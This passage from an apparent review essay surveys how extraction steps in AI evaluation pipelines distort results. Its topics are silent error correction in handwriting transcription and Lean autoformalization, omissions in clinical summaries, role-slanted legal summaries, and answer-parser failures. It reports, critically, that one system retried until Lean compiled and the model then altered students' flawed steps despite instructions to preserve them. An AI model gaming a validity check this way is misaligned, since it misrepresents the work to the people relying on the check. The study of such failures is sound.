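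*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often relied only on stored knowledge when a problem required them to combine it with premises that contradicted it. However, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Cheng, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises and found that models that reliably corrected a false claim on its own often went along with it inside a routine task. Extraction is a routine task, so this is mildly reassuring about whether extractors will pass errors on, although a model can still replace an error without pointing it out.

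### Handwritten maths

Measured rates of silent correction range from under 1% to over 90%, depending mostly on the task. Some of the most careful measurements come from studies of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and which some teachers now use to transcribe and grade handwritten work.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits each image contained. If a model transcribes that equation as 37 × 9 = 333, replacing the wrong answer with the correct product, they call it a repair. A model that reads digits badly will sometimes do this by chance. To estimate how often, they counted each model's misreadings of images in which a triangle replaced the operator, so that there was no arithmetic to correct.

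They then had each model read 300 new false equations three times. Nine of the ten open models made more than twice as many repairs as misreading would explain, even at the low end of the margin of error. The table gives three of these and the three commercial models.

| Model | Repairs in 900 readings | Repairs expected from misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61 | 4.0 |
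| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 |

The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is inconclusive because the model misreads too rarely for a test of this size. Across the ten open models, repairs made up 0.9% to 8.0% of readings. If a fifth of a class's answers were wrong, between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers would get credit they didn't deserve.

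The models can often read the digit that they change. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama put the same image of a handwritten digit into different equations, and asked for the digit and the whole equation in one reply. In the model with the largest discrepancy, 13.7% of replies gave the written digit correctly on one line and then the arithmetically convenient digit in the equation. The opposite happened in at most 1.4%. The model therefore seems to change the digit mostly while writing out the equation. Two human readers who didn't know which equations were false made ten mistakes in 120 readings, and none of those mistakes produced the correct sum.

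When told to copy typed equations exactly, no open model repaired more than 0.7% of them, and five repaired none. Given photographs of 232 handwritten solutions, each with one wrong number planted in it, the ten open models wrote the correct value in 7% to 32% of readings. They wrote a different wrong value, equally far from the one on the page, only three times in total, so misreading can't explain many of the corrections. The rate is higher than for single equations, perhaps because a full solution gives the model more surrounding work from which to infer the right number.

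*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (2026) compared 15 models on handwritten solutions, using a score that penalises models for correcting the students' errors. GPT-4o was penalised heavily, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful.

In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe thousands of calculus answers from a real course. The model sometimes corrected students' mistakes, and it still did so in under 2% of samples after they added an instruction not to. That figure counts all samples, including those with nothing to correct. If one in five answers contained a mistake, 2% of all answers would be 10% of those with mistakes.

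### Proofs translated into formal language

The highest rates come from autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, whose compiler can check proofs mechanically. The translator is the extractor and the compiler is the judge. The compiler is extremely reliable, but it checks only the translation, so if the translator repairs a flawed proof, the compiler will accept the repaired version.

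In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) took problems from two public collections and changed one number or symbol in each, or deleted the justification for one step. In one proof, they changed a step that rewrote 4 as 2² so that it rewrote 4 as 5². ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs into Lean, wrote 2² in its translation instead of the 5² it was given.

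Four theorem-proving models and Gemini-3.1-Pro kept an average of only 6% of the number and symbol edits in proofs and restored the original in the rest. The two specialised systems, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept 42% and 26%. These figures exclude translations that matched neither version. When the edit deleted a justification from a proof in the miniF2F collection, the models filled the gap in 57% to 86% of cases.

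The test conditions encouraged repairs. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles and didn't ask the models to preserve errors. When an edit is inside a proof, the model can also infer the original value from the theorem and the other steps, which are unchanged. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept 79% of number edits when they were in the theorem. Gemini-3.1-Pro kept only 23% of these edits, perhaps because it had seen these public problems in training or could work out the original numbers.

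*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean and tells the student whether the step holds. In undergraduates' own proofs, experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The overall rate of about 3.5% is a poor guide to how often the system misrepresented the incorrect steps, which most needed checking.

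Twelve of the unfaithful translations were automatic corrections of students' mistakes. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer matched. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the system returned the compiler error to the model and had it try again. The model then fixed the mistake to get valid code, although the prompt had told it to preserve the student's meaning even when incorrect. Any pipeline that retries until the output passes a validity check could have the same problem. If a form rejects 31 February as a date, the easiest way for an extractor to complete it is to change the date.

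LeanSide has a partial safeguard. A separate model call translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the student's proof, and the student can compare the result with what they wrote.

### Printed documents

In printed text, models also correct spelling. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents and had 15 systems transcribe them. One kind of alteration scrambled the middle letters of a word, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for documents, restored the original word in 59% of its errors on scrambled English words. The share was 27% for Qwen3.5-4B, under 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and zero for Gemini-3-Flash. Traditional programs that recognise characters without a language model also never restored a word. These are shares of errors, so they don't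 show what proportion of all scrambled words each system changed.

A larger model may make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may be plausible. In an earlier version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3-VL on scientific papers with scrambled words. Scrambling reduced the larger model's accuracy less, but 69% of its errors on the scrambled words restored the original word, compared with 54% for the smaller model.

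Correcting a misspelt word rarely changes a verdict about facts, though it matters where the exact wording is evidence, as in legal records. These experiments are therefore less informative about wrong dates and figures than the ones on handwritten sums. They also cover only text in images. A speech recogniser could make similar corrections when a speaker gives the wrong year, but results for printed pages can't show how often this happens.

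### Copying and quoting

An extractor that copies the source word for word can't correct it. HallDetect, a tool for finding unsupported statements in a model's output, uses this approach. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), who introduce the tool in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, explain that their prompt asks for verbatim claims so that the judge checks the text's actual assertions instead of "silently corrected paraphrases". This is especially important for HallDetect because a single contradicted claim is enough to flag a whole text, and if the extractor corrects the only contradicted claim, the text won't be flagged.

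HallDetect did better than comparable detectors on three of four benchmarks, but those detectors work in quite different ways, so the results don't show how much copying contributed. The best support for copying is indirect. It comes from the very low repair rate for typed equations and the smaller effect that Song and colleagues found where summaries stayed close to the article.

Copying also has drawbacks. A claim copied verbatim keeps any unexplained "he" or "it", and an extractor can't split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into two claims without rewording it.

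A compromise is to let the extractor reword each claim but require it to quote the passage the claim came from. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the judge can see that the quotation has 1920 where the claim has 1919. There is little evidence on how well this works. A program can also take each name, date and number in the extract and search the source for it, much as Tran and colleagues did to measure coverage, and would find that 1919 isn't there. Neither check works on a photograph, where the only text to compare against is another transcription.

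Some pipelines correct claims on purpose. *SUCEA* (2025) describes a fact-checker that rewrites misleading claims and fixes their factual errors, because a corrected claim shares more words with the evidence, which makes the evidence easier to find. This is reasonable as long as the judge then compares the evidence with the original claim.

*AtomEval*, by Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), accepts a rewritten false claim only if the original false statement can still be recovered from it. The same rule would suit an extractor, and tests with planted errors can show whether the extractor follows it.

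### Instructions and training

Telling a model to preserve errors doesn't always stop it from correcting them. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama told the ten open models to transcribe exactly what was on the page even if the equation was wrong, the range of repair rates fell only from 0.9–8.0% to 0.0–6.2%. Six models still made more than twice as many repairs as misreading would explain, and two lost over five percentage points of accuracy on true equations. The results for typed equations, and to some extent Yu and colleagues' results, do support the view that a capable model will preserve errors if the prompt asks it to. The commercial models, which Kawakatsu and Ishiyama didn't test with this instruction, may follow it better.

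There is little evidence either way on whether ordinary claim extractors silently correct errors. Turning typed prose into claims takes more rewording than copying it and less than translating it into Lean, so the rate of silent correction could fall anywhere between the rates for those two tasks. An instruction to preserve errors is still worth including, because it is easy to add and usually helps. It is likely to work better if the model also has an acceptable way to report failure. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids quietly reinterpreting a claim and tells the model to leave a proof open and flag it if the faithful version is too hard to prove. The prompt includes the line "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem," where "sorry" is the word that marks a missing proof in Lean.

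Removing the context that suggests a correction reduces unwanted repairs but also lowers accuracy. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama cropped each symbol and had the models read it alone, six of the ten no longer showed clear signs of repair, but accuracy on true equations fell by 24 to 85 points. Context helps models read messy handwriting. On 171 difficult calculus answers, Yu and colleagues found 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcriptions acceptable, compared with 55% for Mathpix, a more literal tool.

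Training on false examples partly avoids this problem. Song and colleagues added articles with swapped names to a summarizer's training data, and the gap in probability on a harder version of their XSum test shrank from 73 points to 13. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained three models on 3,000 true and false equations mixed with 3,000 other expressions. Repairs fell by 3 to 6 percentage points and accuracy on true equations rose by 4 to 7, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm that the ratio of repairs to misreadings had halved. Only one of the three models also improved on errors in a part of the equation that the training had not covered.

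## What summaries leave out, change and add

A summarizer is supposed to leave things out, so its omissions are harder to assess than those of a claim extractor. Leaving out a drug trial's liver injuries does no harm if the judge's question is about pain relief, but the summarizer often isn't given the question.

### What the rates count

Researchers count errors per summary, per sentence, per claim or per key fact, and the same errors can give very different rates. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of ten sentences each, with two claims in every sentence, and five of the sentences each contain one invented claim. Then 2.5% of claims are invented, and 5% of sentences contain an invented claim. The share of summaries that contain one is 10% if all five are in the same summary and 50% if they are in five different summaries.

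To measure omissions, some researchers count the source sentences that the summary should have covered but didn't. Others list the key facts in the source and check what share the summary includes, so the result depends on who wrote the list.

A low error rate per sentence can still leave many notes with at least one error. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 clinical notes, most of them written by GPT-4 from transcripts of mock GP consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained something that the transcript didn't support, a rate of 1.47%. The average note had 29 sentences. If errors occur independently at a rate r per sentence, a note of n sentences has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of containing at least one. With r = 0.0147 and n = 29, that is 35%.

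However, errors tend to cluster, so this formula usually gives too high a figure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports both kinds of rate, which makes it possible to check the formula. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results, with links to the pages they cite. In that study, the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. An average overview had 13 claims, so the formula predicts that 22% of overviews have no unsupported claims. The actual share was 41.9%, partly because some overviews are very short and a few contain many errors. The share of Asgari and colleagues' notes with an error is therefore probably below 35%, but far above 1.47%.

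### Invention and distortion

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models by how faithful their summaries are since 2023. In the version it introduced in late 2025, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs the model to use only the information in the article and to keep the summary no longer than a fifth of the article. A detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

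Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3% of summaries. Some of the most capable models of the time had much higher rates, including Gemini-3-pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all above 10%. These models reason at length before they answer, though Vectara doesn't show that the reasoning causes the errors. Newer models have replaced all of them, but the result is a reason not to choose an extractor by its general ability. Rates were also higher for longer and more complex articles, which developers have most reason to shorten.

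The ranking has other limits. It counts a summary with one invented detail the same as a summary with ten, and a model that writes a single safe sentence about each article would do very well. The results also depend on the detector. Tamber, Bao and colleagues say in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper about the leaderboard, that limitations in current detection methods led them to develop a second approach, FaithJudge.

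Two other well-known benchmarks can't supply a general error rate for summaries. FaithBench contains only hard cases, so its share of bad summaries is much higher than in ordinary use. Its annotators could also label a passage "questionable", because readers often disagree about whether a summary has gone beyond its source. Google's FACTS Leaderboard covers factual accuracy more broadly. An AI-generated digest of the FACTS paper, Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time, but that figure isn't specific to summaries.

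Xu and colleagues studied AI Overviews, which billions of people see. Over 40 days in spring 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast split these into claims and compared each of the 98,020 claims it could check with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims | Example from an overview |
|---|---|---|
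| Explicit support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Loose support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (one page gives that time, but for 2025) |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

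The 11.0% combines conflicting statements, contradictions and claims that no cited page mentions. Xu and colleagues label the unmentioned claims "omitted", meaning absent from the sources, but here they count as inventions. Such inventions outnumber direct contradictions by 2.6 to 1.

The true rate could be lower than 11.0%. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and many unsupported claims were in overviews that cited such pages. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some overviews also gave live information, such as temperatures, which had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the pages appeared to support only 48% of claims.

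The rate could also be higher. Counting loosely supported claims as errors, as a strict entailment test would, raises it to 15.4%. Human annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and found two mistakes, both too generous. The extraction step also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, and nobody knows how many of those had support. A range of 5% to 15% is easier to defend than "one in nine".

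Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in health searches, but a study of the same product later in 2026 got a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a checkable citation (margin of error 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child had bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

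Differences between the studies could explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and came from a benchmark of realistic health conversations, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are mostly a few words long. Agnoli and colleagues also checked each statement only against the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. The automatic grader was stricter than people, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the 56.7% already corrects for it and human coders who checked 100 statements found support for only 67%.

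An unsupported statement may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and the share of its statements that the sources supported. They suggest that the model may answer partly from memory, or write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. A judge that sees only the overview would attribute to the cited pages statements they don't contain.

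### Omission

These support rates don't measure omission, so an overview can leave out the most important warning on a cited page and still get a perfect score. To measure omission, someone who knows the subject has to read the source and decide what the summary needed to include. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have done this.

The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study also reviewed the transcripts and marked 1,712 of 49,590 sentences (3.45%) as clinically relevant but missing from the note. On average, each note had 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. The omission rate is only a little over twice the 1.47% hallucination rate because it is a share of transcript sentences rather than note sentences, and a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note.

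The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this standard, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is right for individual errors, but there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). A judge checking these notes for unsafe treatment would therefore be misled more often by omissions than by hallucinations.

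Changing the prompt greatly reduced omissions. With one version, GPT-4 made 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A revised version told it to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, to preserve quantities and to write "unknown" when a problem's status was unclear. That reduced major omissions to ten. For notes in a structured format, similar revisions reduced them from 61 to zero. The team repeatedly tested and revised its prompts on mock consultations, so the improvement may be smaller on real ones. The whole team worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, and the model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

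In one of their experiments, the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with writing the note directly from the transcript, this increased hallucinations from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235. Listing facts first may help with other models and tasks, but it adds a second step at which the model can lose or change facts.

#### How hard the reviewers look

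Measured omission rates depend heavily on how reviewers look for omissions. Doctors at Stanford University (2026) who used AI-generated summaries in their work gave feedback on 100 of them, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that searches for likely omissions and ranks them. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. They agreed on an average of 2.84 such omissions per summary, which is a minimum because they reviewed only ten candidates for each.

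The summaries came from different tools and patients, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the review method probably accounts for much of the difference between 25% and 96%. A busy doctor has little reason to reread a whole record to find what a summary left out, whereas the *OmitEHR* reviewers had a list of possible omissions.

Language models can also be poor at finding omissions. When a pipeline using GPT-5-mini selected the candidates for the same 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed an average of only 0.68 omissions per summary, less than a quarter as many. Relying on that pipeline alone would have made the summaries seem much more complete than they were.

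Clinicians also disagree about what matters. Of the *OmitEHR* candidates, 141 were meaningful to at least one of the two clinicians, but only 71 were meaningful to both. An omission rate therefore depends on the reviewer's priorities as well as the summary. It makes more sense for an automated check to test whether the summary contains what the judge needs for its verdict.

People who find omissions don't necessarily fix them. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries, sometimes with flags marking possible omissions and hallucinations. They identified more of the true omissions with the flags. But in GPT-5's assessment of 70 of the edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the flags.

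#### Content the summarizer never receives

Some omissions occur before the model writes anything. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated a summarizer built into the patient records of a seven-hospital system. The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Because hospital notes repeat one another, this doesn't mean it missed 94% of the facts. But if the tool doesn't read the only note that records an allergy, the allergy can't appear in the summary.

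The tool's output also varied between runs. Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A judge could therefore reach different verdicts on the same patient depending on which version it received.

An automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the content units in these summaries as hallucinations, similar to the 11.0% for AI Overviews. But the hospital summaries were much longer, with about 60 units each, so they averaged about seven flagged units, compared with 1.4 unsupported claims per overview. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of units, although the test covered only five summaries.

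#### Human summaries

People make the same kinds of error as models, and studies disagree on whether models omit more than people do. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries written by physicians and by a model for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated the two kinds similarly for quality and preferred them equally often, but the model's summaries contained more errors. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, the extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, and physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucinations. One possible reason is that physicians include things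 they know about a patient that nobody has written down. These additions may be true, but a judge checking the summary against the record would count them as hallucinations.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), a study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, residents working under time pressure edited drafts written by either a model or a physician. Senior physicians rated the versions that began as AI drafts higher for completeness and about the same for concision, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated GP records, clinicians rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, and one of its strengths in those cases was that it didn't leave out important information.

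A summary written by a person may therefore still be too incomplete to judge from. The comparison between human and model summaries also depends on how much time the person had, and some of these studies used models that are now well out of date.

### Video

Video is harder to summarize than text because the model has to notice an event before it can describe it. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), models watched clips and listed events such as collisions with a wall. When many collisions happened in quick succession, Gemini missed most of them, sometimes listing only one or two out of eight. In slower clips with fewer events, models sometimes listed collisions that never happened. If a judge relies on a written summary to decide whether a vehicle hit anything, and the summary omits a collision, the drive will seem uneventful.

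Stronger models seem to make a different mix of errors. *AVSCap* (2026), a study of captions for video with sound, manually analyzed 200 cases. Weaker open models often left out sounds or failed to connect them with what was on screen. Gemini-3-Flash completely missed fewer events, and more of its remaining errors were wrong details or sounds matched with the wrong event. A judge may find these harder to detect, because a detailed but wrong description gives no hint that anything is missing.

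Some of the errors reported in *The Low Frequency Trap* came after extraction, when models listed every collision correctly but gave the wrong total. Counting the entries with a program would have avoided these errors.

### Summaries that lean one way

Random errors partly cancel out when a judge assesses many texts, but errors that consistently favour one conclusion, such as dropped qualifiers, don't. A summarizer could shorten "Pain fell 30% among those who completed the course" to "The treatment reduces pain by 30%". This makes the finding sound stronger by extending it to all patients, presenting one trial's result as a general fact, and adding a causal claim that isn't in the source. A judge given this summary and asked whether the trial report exaggerates would say yes, even though the summarizer introduced the exaggeration.

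Lenient grading can hide such changes. Xu and colleagues counted the overview's claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end as supported, but someone reading only the overview would mistake a guess for a scheduled time.

Asgari and colleagues gave invented causes their own category, which made up 10% of hallucinations. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that said a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would show any change hadn't been done yet. The increase was real, so a check of the drug and dose would find nothing wrong. But a judge relying on the summary would probably be wrong about whether the patient's diabetes was under control.

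Asgari and colleagues' better prompt told the model to be precise and avoid generalising terms. This instruction may have helped preserve qualifiers, but they changed several instructions at once, so its separate effect is unknown.

#### Assigned roles

A summary can also favour the person it is written for. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. For criminal cases, the models took the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a defence attorney, or had no role. Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and checked whether the summary included it.

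Summaries written for attorneys generally included fewer facts than those written for a judge or with no role, but they weren't shorter. For criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words with the defence attorney role and 337 with no role, so the extra words went to something other than facts from the decision.

Assigning the role of defence attorney didn't make the selection of facts more favourable to the defence. Cho and colleagues compared the share of favourable facts that a summary included with the share of unfavourable ones. The favourable share was 1 to 4 percentage points higher in defence summaries, depending on which model did the grading, and nearly 5 points higher in summaries with no role. Roles had a clearer effect on how summaries covered the court's reasoning. All the summaries included more of the reasoning that went against the defence, but the gap was 9 to 11 points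 for prosecutors and only 3 to 4 for defence attorneys.

Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the slant comes from emphasis and argument, which a count of included facts can't measure. A pipeline could verify every fact in a defence summary and still give its judge a partisan account.

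Cho and colleagues used summaries from a Swiss law blog as a human baseline. The blog summaries had the same small skew towards favourable facts as the defence summaries, yet the annotators considered them more balanced. This again suggests that the facts alone don't create the impression of bias.

The prompts explain part of the result. Models in the defence attorney role were told to argue for the client and rebut the other side, and those in the prosecutor role were told to consider evidence in both directions, as Swiss law requires. The models largely did as instructed, so the study doesn't show that a job title alone would produce the same slant.

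An automated check may go wrong if someone reuses a summary written for one side as if it were neutral. Cho and colleagues also suspect that models will infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adapt their summaries without being asked, though they didn't test this. Developers can reduce both risks by generating a new summary for the judge, with a neutral prompt and no access to the user's history.

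## Parsing answers and filling in fields

Extracting a final answer from a response, or a date from a contract, leaves less room for judgement than writing a summary. The extract is one short value that simple text patterns can often find. But a wrong value usually looks as tidy as the right one, so mistakes are easy to miss.

### How an answer parser works

Most answer parsers are cascades, meaning that they try a list of rules in order and stop at the first one that matches. Suppose a maths question asks how many dolls Sally bought on the second day, and a model ends its working with "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls." A simple cascade might process the response like this:

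| Rule | What the parser looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text after "Final answer:" | No match |
| 2 | A boxed expression, or text after "the answer is" | No match |
| 3 | The first number in the response | 2 |

The program compares 2 with the 9 in the answer key and marks the model wrong. The model had the right answer and the comparison worked, so the error comes from extraction. Taking the last number would fix this case but fail on "Sally bought 9 dolls on day 2."

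Multiple-choice parsers have similar problems. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes the parser used for MMLU-Pro, an exam with options labelled A to J. The parser tries three rules in order: find "answer is" followed by a letter, find "Answer:" followed by a letter, and find the last standalone capital letter from A to J. If all three fail, it picks an option at random. The third rule can't distinguish option I from the pronoun, so it could read "I can't tell from the information given" as a choice of option I.

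Nowak and colleagues built a similar cascade for 13 open models, which they told to write out the chosen option in full. Their last rule takes the final sentence of the response, and a second model then finds the option closest to it in meaning. For Gemma-3-12B, the first rule handled 99.6% of responses. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B it handled only 73%, and 17% reached the last rule, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. The cascade still returned an answer almost every time for every model, so a low failure rate may just mean that the last rule accepts nearly anything. The share of responses that each rule handles is more informative, because the later rules involve more guesswork.

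Some researchers report parsing failures separately from wrong answers. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (Powers, Seum and Slhoub, 2026) sorts three small models' responses to maths problems into four classes: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (no usable answer found) and hard failure (the model crashed, timed out or returned nothing). Under this scheme, misreading Sally's 9 as 2 would count as a wrong answer, because the parser found a number.

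Powers and colleagues found that Phi3:3.8b got 28.9% of calculus problems right but only 2.5% of eighth-grade problems, on which the other two models scored 67.5% and 78.3%. They attribute Phi3's low scores to wrong answers because extraction failures were rare, though they add that the prompt format may not have suited the model. But a low extraction-failure rate doesn't rule out misread answers, and it would be odd for a model to do so much worse on the easier subject. Reading some of the responses would probably settle the question, but the study's underlying records are not available for release.

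Researchers also disagree about how to score a response that the parser can't read. Powers and colleagues count it as incorrect, while others leave it out of the calculation. If a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 incorrect answers and 20 that the parser can't read, its accuracy is 60% by the first method and 75% by the second. Counting unreadable responses as incorrect penalises a model for its formatting, but leaving them out rewards it for failing to answer hard questions.

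### Failure rates and rankings

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how much parsing distorts scores across 36 models and 15 tasks. They treated a larger model's verdicts on the full responses as correct, and human evaluators agreed with those verdicts 97.5% of the time.

On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, medium and large models almost always produced an answer the parser could find. Maths answers were much harder to parse. Llama-3 70B gave its answer in the wrong format in over 60% of maths responses, and Qwen-3 32B did so in about 20%. Larger models generally followed the format better, but not reliably, as the Llama-3 family shows. The table gives the Llama-3 family's maths results, with losses in percentage points of accuracy.

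| Llama-3 model | Lost to parsing failures | Lost to matching errors | Average change in rank among 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 11.1 | 0.8 | Down 0.8 |
| 3B | 2.6 | 4.4 | Up 1.7 |
| 8B | 0.8 | 4.6 | Up 4.2 |
| 70B | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |

The 70B model therefore fell 13 places mainly because of how it presented its answers. The 8B model lost accuracy too, but it rose four places because other models lost more.

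Scoring answers as wrong when they break the required format can change how models rank. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems but breaks the format in 30% of its responses, whether or not the answer is right. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Model B solves 75% of the problems but always follows the format, so it scores 75% and ranks higher. If every model broke the format equally often, all the scores would fall but the order would stay the same. In practice, the rate of format errors depends on the model's family, size and training, and on the task.

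Some responses that can't be parsed contain no correct answer, so a better parser wouldn't help with them. Qwen-3 32B lost only 2.6 points to parsing in maths, even though the parser couldn't read about a fifth of its responses, so most of those responses must have been wrong or unfinished. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and some may have reached the limit before the model gave an answer. Powers and colleagues turned off thinking mode in a smaller Qwen model because the model could use up most of its allowance before writing the final answer.

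Matching errors can change rankings just as much. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B fell nearly 18 places. It lost only half a point of accuracy to parsing failures, but another 23 points when the program compared the parsed answers with the key. Gemma-3 4B lost almost nothing on the same questions and rose six places. On questions about a passage, the parser found nearly all of the Gemma-3 models' answers, but all except the smallest model lost 27 to 31 points in matching, often because they had written more than the key contained. Fixing only the parser would leave most of these errors in place.

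### Number formats that looked like language gaps

Parsing errors can make a model seem weaker in some languages than in others on a multilingual test. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. With a widely used parser, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Other models also did badly in French, which was surprising because French has so much training data.

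The parser assumed that numbers followed English conventions. It removed commas, took the last number after the word for "answer", and dropped any zeros after a full stop. If a model wrote two thousand as "2.000", as French writers may, the parser reduced it to 2. It would also turn a price of "12,00" into 1200, and "10 000" into 000.

Peter and colleagues rewrote the parser to take the last number in the whole response and to drop two zeros after either a comma or a full stop. With no other change, GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 90.0%, which moved the model from tenth of 11 to a tie for sixth. The two DeepSeek models' French scores didn't change, presumably because those models wrote numbers in a form the old parser could read. In Bengali, Gemma3 27B often used Bengali digits, which the old parser didn't convert. Converting them raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

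The parser caused only part of the gap. Peter and colleagues also found mistranslated questions, such as a German version that asked how many girls were in the girl scouts when the English asked how many were not. With both problems corrected, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, a difference of three questions. Weaker models still had somewhat larger gaps, so some real differences between languages may remain.

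The new parser works partly because every MGSM answer is a whole number, and Peter and colleagues warn that it needs revising before anyone uses it for another task. "2.000" could be two thousand or a measurement to three decimal places, and a pattern can't distinguish the two without information about the language and the question. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable unless both teams used the same parser, which is one reason to record the parser's version and keep the raw responses.

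### Graders that read the whole response

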